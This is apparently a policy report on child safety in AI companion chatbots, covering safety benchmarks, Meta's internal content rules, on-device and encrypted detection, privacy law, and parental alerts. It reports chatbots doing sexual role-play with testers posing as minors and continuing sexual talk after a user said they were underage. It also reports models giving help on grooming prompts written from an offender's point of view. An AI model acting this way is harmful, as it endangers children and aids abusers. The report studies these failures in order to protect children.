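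Companies object that testers set out to provoke harmful replies. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots had taken part in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors, Meta called the tests manufactured. It said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. That is one reply in 5,000, so a child who received 100 replies a day would get one about every 50 days if they were spread evenly. They almost certainly aren't, because a child in a romantic role-play will get far more of them than one who asks about homework. Both kinds of evidence are useful, since the tests show what a child can easily reach and Meta's figure gives the share of all replies to under-18s that were sexual by Meta's own definition.

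Children don't always seek out sexual content. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, one user said a bot started flirting during role-play and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. AI Accountability Lab didn't test with child accounts, but it recorded 55 examples of erotic content or stereotyping in the design and content of the five apps it studied, including incest themes and relationship types with possessive or abusive dynamics.

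CAREBench is broader and easier to repeat, but it tests single messages. It has 500 prompts, some written from the perspective of a child and others from that of someone who wants to harm one. Seven models answered each prompt three times, and their failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and child exploitation, which are written from the offender's perspective. A groomer can therefore get help from a chatbot without contacting a child on the platform, and only checks on the groomer's requests and the chatbot's replies would reveal it.

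On prompts about emotional dependency, GPT-5.5 failed 44% of the time and Claude Fable 5 failed 17%. Three language models marked the responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight. This might favour Anthropic's other models, although Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgments. A model that refused everything would have passed almost every prompt, so a low failure rate doesn't prove that a chatbot treats children well.

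### Meta's internal rules

A check on a chatbot's messages can only enforce the standard the company sets. In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

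Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

A filter could have enforced Meta's original rules perfectly and still let a chatbot flirt with a 13-year-old. Meta's error rate would not have revealed the problem, because the flirtation didn't count as an error. An outside auditor therefore needs to see a company's written definitions as well as its test results.

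### Do output checks avoid the privacy problem?

Training, character review and simulated accounts require no real child's messages. Privacy questions arise mainly with the reply filter because it runs during real conversations, although it needs no history of the child.

A chatbot's reply often repeats what the child said. "I'm so sorry your stepfather hits you" reveals as much as the child's own message did. If the company stores every reply that its filter blocks, together with the account number, it will build up a file of children's most sensitive conversations while believing that it monitors only its own product. It can avoid most of this by deleting the text after the check and keeping only a count of blocked replies for each character. If one character's count rises, the company can test that character with a simulated account instead of reading children's chats.

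Some replies also can't be judged without the message before them. "Yes, I'd love to see it" is a fine answer to a child who has drawn a horse, but not to one who has offered a photo of herself undressed. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested how much this context helps detect chatbots that exploit vulnerable customers. The best detector was right 79.3% of the time when it read only the reply, and 83.0% when it also read the customer's message. If the same held for children, a filter that read only the chatbot's replies would lose some accuracy but still be useful. A filter that also read the child's latest message and then discarded it would be only slightly more intrusive.

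Isolation is harder to detect this way because it can build up over weeks of replies that each seem affectionate. A service could look for the pattern in one child's chat history, but that would raise the problem of longitudinal detection again. It could instead run a simulated child through several weeks of conversation with the same character. This would find characters that tend to isolate users, but would miss a single conversation that went wrong in an unusual way.

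The strictest settings also depend on knowing the user's age. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports that parents and experts strongly agreed that sexually explicit talk is wrong for every minor. They considered talk of crushes acceptable at 12 or 13, but disagreed about whether kissing and suggestive themes were suitable from about 14 or only from 18. A filter that follows these views has to distinguish younger minors from older ones, as well as minors from adults.

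Companies differ widely in how they identify minors. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared six romantic AI platforms and found that the Chinese ones used real-name checks. On one of them, Maoxiang, a verified minor can't leave the restricted mode before turning 18. The English-language platforms mostly just stated an age limit. Replika and Nomi, for example, said they were for adults and might delete children's accounts, but didn't explain how they would find those accounts.

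A company can block the worst content without a real-name check by giving everyone the child settings by default. It needs to know a child's age only if it wants to allow love stories for a 16-year-old but not for a 12-year-old.

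## Can detection run on the child's own device?

A classifier can run on a child's phone without sharing its results with the company. Apple and Google already check for nude images this way. Text classifiers small enough for a phone also exist, but the one tested most thoroughly on mental health was clearly worse than larger models at recognising suicide risk. A more basic problem is that an AI companion usually runs on the company's server, so the company receives the conversation wherever the classifier runs.

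### How a detector fits on a phone

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes (GB) if each uses 16 bits, but only about 2 GB if developers round each one to 4 bits. This rounding, called quantisation, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a small model to copy a large model's answers.

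A text classifier on the girl's phone would work roughly like this:

1. The company trains and compresses the model, then sends it to her phone with the app.
2. When she presses send, the app gives the model her message and perhaps the last few turns of the chat.
3. The phone's processor calculates a risk score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the app shows her a helpline number.
5. The app deletes the score or keeps it on the phone to compare with later ones.

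None of these steps requires the phone to send anything out. But the same app could easily send the company the score, a weekly count of flags or a full report. "On-device" means only that the calculation happens on the phone, so a parent can't tell from that label who learns the result.

### Warnings about nude images

Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos on a child's device for nudity, gore and violence. It warns the child and suggests contacting someone they trust. Apple says it doesn't receive the images or learn whether the software detected anything. The feature doesn't notify parents or anyone else. However, if a parent has set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 needs the parent to enter it before viewing the image, so the parent may find out anyway.

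Google Messages blurs images that may contain nudity and warns children before they open, send or forward one. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, the warnings are on by default for supervised children and signed-in teenagers. An Android component called SafetyCore checks the images, but only when an app requests it. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that SafetyCore doesn't send the images or the results to Google's servers. Google warns that the feature sometimes flags harmless images and misses nude ones.

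Detecting nudity in images is easier than detecting self-harm, because a single picture usually shows whether someone is naked. Apple lets other developers use its nudity detector, so a game with a chat feature could use it to warn a boy before he sends a photo to a man he met in the game.

### How accurate small text models are

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues trained small classifiers to copy the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, then tested them all on the same prompts.

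| Model | Parameters | F1 on self-harm content | False alarms on harmless prompts | Typical delay on two processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.66 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.67 | 10.3% | 28 ms |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 0.54 | 3.8% | 179 ms (compressed) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.68 | 4.8% | Usually seconds |

The two smallest models nearly matched the large one at detecting self-harm but raised many more false alarms. Many of the harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so false-alarm rates would probably be lower in ordinary chat. The researchers measured the delays on a desktop computer, and a phone could be slower.

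In this test, "self-harm" meant encouraging suicide or self-injury or giving instructions for it. A girl who writes that everyone would be better off without her does neither, so these models are better suited to checking a chatbot's replies than to detecting that a child is in danger.

In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) came closer to that task by training a 4-billion-parameter model to recognise stress, depression and suicide risk in Reddit posts. They compressed the model to a 2.33 GB file and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, where it used about 3 GB of the phone's 8 GB of memory.

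Menta was about as accurate as two larger models on stress and depression, but less accurate on suicide. It was right 60% of the time when distinguishing suicidal posts from depressed ones, compared with 72% and 68% for the larger models. When detecting whether a person's posts showed any suicide risk, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 73% and 87%. It also performed poorly on long texts. In one case it classified a supportive discussion as suicidal behaviour, apparently because the thread was long and repeated the word "behavior".

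The weakness seems to come from the model's size, not from running it on a phone. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, ran a model on a real phone, and it gave the same pass-or-fail result as the server on 171 of 180 items. Phones with more memory could therefore run better detectors, but no published test seems to have measured a phone-sized model on children's conversations with an AI companion.

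### The company still receives the chat

The server that generates the reply receives the child's message even if detection runs on the child's device. Local detection can only avoid creating more data, such as a risk score attached to the child's account or a copy of the message for an outside moderation company.

Above all, on-device detection could avoid creating a record of her moods. Her phone could keep notes of her earlier remarks and connect them to her question about the dog. *MobileGrail* (2026), a system for checking AI agents that operate phone apps, shows that a phone can do something similar. It reads the last three steps of a task and a state carried forward from earlier steps, instead of rereading everything. A companion app could store a short risk history in the same way.

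Running detection on the child's device protects her privacy only if the company also deletes her chats. A company that keeps six months of transcripts so that she can scroll back could calculate the same risk history from them at any time.

Any response beyond a helpline banner also requires the phone to reveal some information. For the chatbot to ask the child whether she is safe, the app must signal the server to use its crisis instructions, which reveals that the detector flagged her.

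The chat stays private only if the companion runs on the phone. A small model can run there, but there is little room for a separate safety model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) reports that adding one roughly doubles the memory and computing needed. Its alternative is a "soft prompt", a short string of learned numbers that steers the main model towards safe replies. On phones with Qualcomm chips, this added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computing. The soft prompt makes replies safer but doesn't produce a risk score. A companion small enough for a phone may also, like Menta, be worse at recognising that a child is suicidal.

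### Three ways to hide more

Other techniques protect text that leaves the phone, but they differ in what they hide. Federated learning, for example, protects text only while a detector is being trained, not when it is used.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device detection | The risk score, but not the chat | The company | Less accurate models |
| Secured hardware | The chat and the score | The company's staff and its other systems | Some delay; no routine human review |
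| Computing on encrypted text | The message and the score | The server running the classifier | Far too slow for a chatbot |
| Federated learning | The raw text used for training | The company training the model | Needs many phones and labelled chats |

**Secured hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a sealed area inside a server's chips that the server's own administrators can't read. In May 2026, Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced a chatbot mode called Incognito Chat that uses one. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

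1. The phone contacts Meta through another company's relay, which knows who the user is but can't read the message. Meta's gateway receives the encrypted message without learning who sent it.
2. The phone asks the secured hardware to prove that it is running the exact code that Meta has published a record of. If the proof fails, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the secured hardware shares.
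4. The hardware decrypts the message, runs the chatbot and the safety classifiers, and sends back an encrypted reply.
5. It then deletes the text.

This works better for an AI companion than on-device detection because it hides the whole conversation but still lets a large model check it. The chatbot can steer a suicidal user towards help without anyone at Meta knowing. Good Morning America reports that the chatbot can also refuse to answer or stop responding altogether, and that users must confirm their age because Meta bars children under 13.

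But no person can review a conversation unless the user reports it. The chatbot also retains nothing from a chat after it ends, so it can't connect hints from different days. And a company that can't read chats can't infer a user's age from them unless it also runs an age classifier inside the secured hardware.

Users still have to trust the chips, the code and the relay. Christakis and Swire describe two outside audits of Meta's system. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. NCC Group warned that Meta could identify users if it colluded with the relay company. Researchers have also broken into this kind of hardware, and slides from a 2026 USENIX conference refer to "known attacks on current hardware".

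The delay is tolerable. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a similar system built on Nvidia's H100 chips, and a related paper, *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, found that a basic version made the model 1.87 times slower. Other companies already use the approach. heise online's *Confer* describes a chatbot that relies on it, made by the founder of the messaging app Signal, and Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a version for features on its Pixel phones.

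On-device detection could also make companies harder to hold responsible. Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths often depend on what the company knew, and here the company has chosen a design that keeps it from knowing. Christakis and Swire conclude that courts and regulators would have to examine how the company designed its classifiers instead of how it handled a particular conversation. The company could still meet part of California's new crisis rule by connecting a child directly to a crisis line.

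Homomorphic encryption lets a server classify a message without decrypting it. The phone encrypts the message and keeps the key. The server runs its classifier on the encrypted text and returns an encrypted score, which only the phone can read. Secure multiparty computation instead splits the calculation between parties so that none of them sees the whole message.

These methods don't require users to trust a chip in the company's building, but they are very slow. *Proof-of-Concept* says that privacy techniques other than secured hardware either reduce quality or are "several orders of magnitude slower". At a thousand times slower, a classifier that takes 10 milliseconds would take 10 seconds, and a large chatbot would be unusable. A company could run only the classifier this way, but that would add little privacy if the chatbot received the same message unencrypted.

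**Federated learning** lets developers train a detector on real conversations without collecting them. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it on the chats stored on that phone and sends back only the changes to the model. The server averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and repeats the process.

*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) simulates this for grooming. It compares a federated detector, trained without pooling the chats, with one trained on pooled chats. When both were set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the federated detector had an F1 score of 0.83 and the other had 0.85, so keeping the chats apart reduced accuracy very little.

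Someone could still reconstruct parts of a child's chats from the changes her phone sends. To prevent this, developers can add random noise, a technique called differential privacy, but the protection depends on where they add it. The detector caught 85% of grooming conversations without noise, but only 64% when each phone added noise to its own text data. It caught 86% when the server added noise after combining the changes, but this meant the server received each phone's changes before noise was added. *FedMentor* (2025) applies the same combination of techniques to language models for mental health.

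The grooming chats in the simulation came from adult decoys, which weakens the result. Training on real phones would also require someone to label the chats, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that children who trust their groomer may not realise there is anything to report.

### Whether local processing is monitoring in law

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and is responsible for the processing. A company that designs the classifier, sets the threshold and chooses what happens next seems to be a controller, even if the result never leaves the phone. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. So the company might still need an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data to calculate a self-harm score on the girl's phone. But it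 would find it much easier to show that the processing was proportionate, because nobody receives the score.

Under a separate EU rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a company needs consent to store information on a user's device or access information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested or is done only to transmit a message. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, has published guidelines on the rule's scope, but they don't cover these exemptions. According to the law firm Hunton, the 2023 draft applied the rule to some local processing when information leaves the device. The final version of October 2024 changed little, and a legal note on Mondaq calls its interpretation of "storage" and "access" very wide.

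A detector that sends the company even a single flag therefore probably falls under the rule, while one that sends nothing has a better chance of avoiding it. But the company also stores the detector's model on the phone, so it would have to argue that the detector is a necessary part of the companion, even though the child asked only for someone to talk to.

India's Act does not define "behavioural monitoring", and the term is harder to apply to detection on the child's own device. A company could argue that monitoring requires somebody to watch, and nobody watches a score that stays on the phone. The opposing argument is that the Act restricts what a company does with a child's data, and the company's software is still tracking the child's behaviour. That argument is strongest when the app keeps a risk history for weeks, because keeping such a history is what the ban describes, even if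 it is stored on the phone.

The Indian Act doesn't apply to an individual who processes data for personal or domestic purposes. A father who installed an independent detector on his daughter's phone could rely on this exemption, but the companion company probably couldn't.

American law leaves more room for on-device detection. COPPA restricts the collection of children's personal information, and it isn't clear that a company collects a score it never receives. New York's twelve-hour memory rule may still be a problem, because it makes no exception for on-device use.

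### Could someone widen the scanner?

Client-side scanning is software that inspects private content on a user's own device. Security researchers have argued about it since well before AI companions. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare each photo with known child abuse images before uploading it to iCloud, and that it would report accounts with enough matches. Critics objected that a government could force Apple to search for other images, such as political ones. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

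The objection applies to text as well. Encryption protects a message only after it leaves the phone, and a scanner reads it before that. Once every phone has a scanner, a company or government can use an update to change what the scanner looks for, and a few more lines of code can make it report what it finds.

The usual reply is that detection is different if it only helps the user and reports to nobody. A girl who sees a helpline number can use it or ignore it, and a false alarm reveals nothing about her to anyone else. This is a good defence of Communication Safety as it works now, but the design can easily change, as it has before. MacRumors (2021) described an early version that checked for nudity and could notify the parents of children under 13. Apple has since removed the notifications, added detection of gore and violence, and made the detector available to other apps. According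 to Android Authority, Google describes SafetyCore as infrastructure for protecting users of apps in general, which suggests that it will do more than detect nudity.

None of these changes was malicious, and removing the alerts made the feature more private. But users depended on the companies' choices each time. A company can make its promise more credible by running the detector without network access, publishing each version, and committing by contract never to add reporting.

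A detector that warns only the child also can't get help if the child dismisses the warning. This matters most in grooming, where the child may trust the groomer more than the app.

### Updates, audits and cheap phones

An update to a detector on a server reaches every user at once, but a child's phone may for months run an old version that would miss new slang. The child could also avoid updates altogether.

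On-device detection is easier to audit in one way, because researchers can take the model from a phone and test it as often as they like. A groomer could do the same, rewriting a message until the detector passed it. The company learns little about the detector's mistakes if no results reach it. Phones could send encrypted counts of flags and dismissed warnings to secured hardware that releases only the totals. The USENIX slides describe such a system, which can prove to each phone that the operator sees its data only after it has been combined with data from other phones.

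Many people use companions in a browser. A web page can run a small classifier, but few users would wait for a 2.33 GB model to download before chatting. The company would probably have to check browser chats on its server, so a child's privacy would depend on whether she opened the app or the website.

On a shared phone, a local risk history can combine several people's activity. A brother's messages might raise his sister's score, or the app might show him a helpline banner meant for her. Anyone who knows the passcode can also get to the history, and that may include the person the child is afraid of.

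Cheap phones are the hardest to support. Shekar and colleagues say typical phones, laptops and desktops have 8 to 32 GB of memory, and warn that a poorly chosen model could leave a device unrecoverable. Many budget phones have 4 GB or less, so Menta would take up most of their memory. These phones could run MiniLM, but in a test by Cruz Filho and colleagues it wrongly flagged about one in five harmless prompts. Unless small models improve, children with the cheapest phones would either get the least reliable detectors or have to send their messages to a server for checking.

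## Do parental controls and alerts protect children?

A child can ignore a warning that only she sees, so companies increasingly involve her parents. Parental controls let a parent change how a chatbot works for a child, and parental alerts tell the parent when the service detects serious danger. Where figures exist, few families use these controls, and a teenager can get around most of them with a second account. Alerts could save a child whose parents had noticed nothing. But no company seems to have published how often its alerts are right, and research on medical confidentiality suggests that some teenagers would confide less if their parents might find out.

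### What parents can change and see

| Service | What a parent can change | What a parent can see | Self-harm alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Blocked hours, memory, voice, images, use of chats for training | The settings, but no chats | Yes |
| Meta AI | Time limits and breaks in Meta's apps, a stricter content setting | Up to 10 topics from the past week | Yes |
| Gemini, under 13 | Whether the child can use it at all | No reports on chats | Apparently in development |
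| Character.AI | Very little, since it no longer offers under-18s open-ended chat | Weekly time spent and top characters | Not part of the weekly report |

ChatGPT has the most settings. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation, and the teenager then can't change the settings the parent controls. By default, ChatGPT uses saved memories in most regions and OpenAI may train its models on the teenager's chats, but the parent can turn both settings off, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will require memory to be off by default for under-16s. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that linking is optional even in the teen version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026.

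Meta shows parents the topics of a teenager's AI conversations instead of the messages, and the teenager can see the same list. The topics are broad: "Relationships" covers couples, friendships, families and self-identity, and parents see every possible sub-topic whichever one the teenager asked about. Parents would probably see the same thing whether a boy asked if he was gay or how to comfort a friend. This protects a boy who asked about his sexuality, but it gives parents little to act on, and an anxious parent may assume the worst. The topic appears even if the chatbot refused to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

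Parents can't turn off Meta's assistant for their teenagers (Fortune, 2025). In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised to let parents turn off Meta's AI characters, but Meta has since removed teenagers' access to the characters.

A parent must turn on Gemini before a child under 13 can use it, and Google doesn't offer it to supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. In *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*, Oberoi (2026) calls this control "all or nothing" and found signs that Google was building daily time limits. Google has also made parental controls easier to use by adding an assistant that changes settings when a parent asks (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*).

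Character.AI's weekly email to parents contains none of the teenager's chats (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*). Parents receive it only if the teenager enters their email address, so it mostly reaches parents whose children are willing to involve them.

### How many families use them

The best figures on how many parents use these controls come from social networks. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents supervising them had changed any settings. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that month that parents had linked to about 400,000 teenagers' accounts, or about 2% of the company's roughly 20 million American teenage users.

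Use of parental supervision has grown since then. Meta says the number of American teenagers enrolled in its supervision tools more than doubled in the year to April 2026, but it gives no starting figure. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many ChatGPT accounts families have linked or how many teenagers have unlinked theirs.

Many parents also don't know there is anything to supervise, as the Australian survey found for companion apps.

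A teenager can unlink a ChatGPT account at any time, though OpenAI then notifies the parent. A second account is harder to notice. Consumer Reports points out that teenagers can sign up with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* tested the controls soon after they launched in 2025 and got round them in about five minutes by logging out and making a new account. Age prediction might put a second account into the teen version, but it wouldn't link it to a parent, so nobody would get an alert. Character.AI had the same weakness in 2025, when Futurism found that a new account needed little more than a working email address.

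Nobody has published how often teenagers get around parental controls and alerts. Those most determined to hide something have the strongest reason to try, so alerts may work worst for some of the children who most need them.

Supporters of parental controls argue that families differ and that a parent's judgment suits a child's needs better than a general rule does. Ambrose (2026) makes this case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and prefers controls to bans and universal age checks. Emily Cherkin, a consultant on children's screen use, told Consumer Reports that the controls leave parents to manage a risk that companies should have designed out. Her objection is hard to dismiss when so few parents use the controls, and what a child gets by default matters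 more than a setting her parents may never open.

### How a service decides to alert a parent

Suppose the 15-year-old tells Meta AI that everyone would be better off without her, and that her mother supervises her account. Meta (2026) describes roughly this process:

1. The chatbot refers her to a helpline and encourages her to talk to a parent or another trusted adult.
2. A separate AI system looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and flags the chat.
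3. A person reviews it. If the girl's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts her mother anyway.
4. Her mother receives the alert, with expert advice on how to raise the subject.

OpenAI's threshold seems higher, since trained reviewers must identify a serious self-harm concern before the company notifies a parent. The notice briefly describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply a transcript. OpenAI also alerts parents to possible disordered eating after human review, and to some violent conversations, which may go through a different process.

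The girl's message might therefore trigger an alert on Meta AI but not on ChatGPT. Her question about who would look after her dog would probably not trigger an alert on either.

Instagram's search alerts, by contrast, notify parents only after a teenager tries several searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Meta chose this threshold partly because parents might stop paying attention if it sent too many alerts. Meta extended the alerts to Facebook in October (Bell, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, 2026).

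Teenagers usually learn that alerts exist, but may not learn when one is sent. Meta told supervised teenagers in advance about the search alerts. Google had no alerts for Gemini in early November, but *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) describes unreleased text for a banner telling the child that Gemini would notify a parent about chats "related to hurting yourself". Adam's Law will require a company to tell the child when it sends an alert.

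### How often alerts are right

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many were false or how many children they helped. Both companies admit that some alerts will be false alarms. Meta says it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year, but those followed posts by users of all ages on Facebook and Instagram.

School monitoring software provides the nearest comparison. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle's software had raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. The alerts covered self-harm and other dangers. Gaggle uses human reviewers, so the figure suggests that reviewers who know only what a child typed will still pass on many false alarms. Even so, one real case in three alerts would be far better than the one in eight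 expected from a typical classifier working alone.

Human review also takes time. When Fowler simulated a teenager in distress, the alert took about 24 hours to arrive. OpenAI warns parents that its notifications are not real-time monitoring.

### What a parent can do that a chatbot can't

The best argument for alerts is that they let a parent lock away medicines, stay with the child through the night or drive her to a hospital. There is good evidence that access to dangerous things matters. Grossman, Mueller and colleagues (2005) compared American households where a young person had shot themselves or someone else to similar gun-owning households. The odds of such a shooting were about 73% lower when the owner kept the gun locked. People who lock up guns may also be more careful in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

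The speed of an alert also matters. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients in an Austrian hospital after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of the attempt ten minutes or less before making it. The patients were not teenagers using chatbots, but if many young people act as quickly, an alert that arrives the next day is too late for a rescue. It would be more useful earlier, when a child has expressed suicidal thoughts but made no plan, and a parent still has time to empty the medicine cabinet.

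*Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that it is better to alert a parent and sometimes be wrong "than to stay silent". This is persuasive if a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation, but in some families the consequences are much worse.

### Does parental monitoring reduce harm?

No published trial seems to have tested whether alerts from a chatbot prevent self-harm. Research on older kinds of monitoring is discouraging, though most of it can't show cause and effect.

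Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Most of what the parents knew about their children came from what the children chose to tell them, and this openness predicted good behaviour better than parents' questions or rules did. Researchers had often taken it as evidence that monitoring works when well-informed parents tended to have children who got into less trouble. An alert gives a parent information without the relationship that usually produces it, so it may not bring the same benefits.

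Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 American parents and their teenagers about monitoring apps. Parents were more likely to use the apps if their teenager had been a victim of online abuse or had problems with friends. The apps may have failed to protect these teenagers, or parents may have installed them because something had already gone wrong. Przybylski and Nash (2017) found little sign that British 12- to 15-year-olds had fewer upsetting experiences online when their homes used internet filters. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2024) reviewed 40 studies of parental control tools and found a mixture of benefits, harms and no effect.

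None of this is direct evidence against chatbot alerts. Most of these tools monitor or block a lot of ordinary activity, whereas an alert should be rare and concern only serious danger.

### Unsafe homes and secrets

The parent who receives an alert may be the reason the child is suicidal. Dube, Anda and colleagues (2001) surveyed more than 17,000 American adults about adversity in childhood. Each type they asked about, including physical abuse and violence in the home, was associated with two to five times the risk of having attempted suicide. Children who trigger alerts are therefore more likely than other children to live in unsafe homes, so a company can't assume that dangerous families are as rare among those it contacts as in the general population.

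A girl who writes that she wants to die may not mention that her father hits her. A human reviewer may then miss the danger at home, and California's exception for dangerous homes would not help her.

An alert can also expose a child's sexuality. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, 29% of LGBTQ students said that school monitoring software had led to someone outing them or another student they knew. Because that figure includes students who only knew someone who was outed, it doesn't show how common outing is.

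Leaving the transcript out of an alert reduces the risk of exposing a child's private conversations but can't remove it. A mother who learns that her son has talked about suicide will want to know why, and may demand his phone. If he has written about a boyfriend, she could find that out too.

### Would teenagers stop confiding?

Some children tell chatbots about their problems because they don't want to tell anyone they know. *A 'friend' in your pocket?*, by the Dutch privacy group Privacy First, cites a young user who shared little with other people but felt able to speak freely to ChatGPT. Schenck worries that a banner about alerts might stop such teenagers from mentioning their problems at all and leave their parents knowing even less.

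Doctors have faced this problem for decades, and the best experiment on it is by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997). They randomly assigned 562 Californian high-school students to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor, in which the doctor either promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions for serious danger, or didn't mention it.

| What the doctor said | Willing to return for future care |
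|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

Either promise also made students more willing to disclose sensitive information, raising the share from 39% to about 47%. The exceptions put some students off, but a promise that stated its exceptions still worked better than no promise. A chatbot that explains clearly what it will and won't tell a parent might therefore drive away fewer teenagers than one that doesn't. The wording probably matters, because the students heard a reassurance, while a banner that mentions only the alert is a warning.

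Surveys suggest that many teenagers would forgo some health care to keep their parents from finding out. Cheng, Savageau and colleagues (1993) questioned 1,295 high-school students in Massachusetts, and 25% said they would go without health care in some situations if their parents might find out. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) asked 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents they wanted contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, but only about 1% said they would stop having sex. If suicidal teenagers reacted the same way to parental alerts, they would ask for help less often even though they needed it just as much.

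The teenagers at greatest risk may be the most easily deterred from seeking help by worries about confidentiality. Lehrer, Pantell and colleagues (2007) studied American teenagers who had gone without care they thought they needed. Those who gave confidentiality as a reason were more likely than the others to report symptoms of depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

These studies are old, and the experiment and both surveys asked what teenagers would do, which may differ from what they do. A chatbot is also easier to confide in than a doctor, because a teenager can use it alone at night. But the studies' findings are all consistent, and companies could now measure the effect directly by comparing how often teenagers mention distress before and after their accounts are linked. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

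### What children's rights standards require

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child addressed digital monitoring in its General Comment No. 25 (2021). The comment is the committee's official but non-binding interpretation of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which India, the UK and every EU country have joined. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

The comment accepts monitoring that interferes with a child's privacy if the law provides for it and it is proportionate, collects as little data as possible and serves the child's best interests. But digital surveillance should not happen "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge", and anyone who uses it should consider the least intrusive method that would work. Parents' monitoring should also be proportionate and take account of the child's growing maturity. The committee warns that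 careless safety monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

By this standard, a rare alert that the child knows about is much easier to defend than a weekly report on what she discusses. The scanning behind the alert is harder to defend, because the service has to check every child's messages to find the few that warrant one. The standard's emphasis on maturity also counts against a single alert setting for all minors, which treats a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old alike.

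### Getting help without telling a parent

The simplest alternative to alerting parents is to connect the child to a crisis counsellor inside the chat. The child gets a trained person at once, and her parents need not know. Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys of people who had used the online chat of the main American crisis line. About two-thirds of the suicidal respondents found it helpful, and just under half said they felt less suicidal afterwards. People who found it unhelpful may have been less likely to answer the survey. The main weaknesses are that the child has to accept the offer and that a counsellor on chat can't lock away pills in the child's home.

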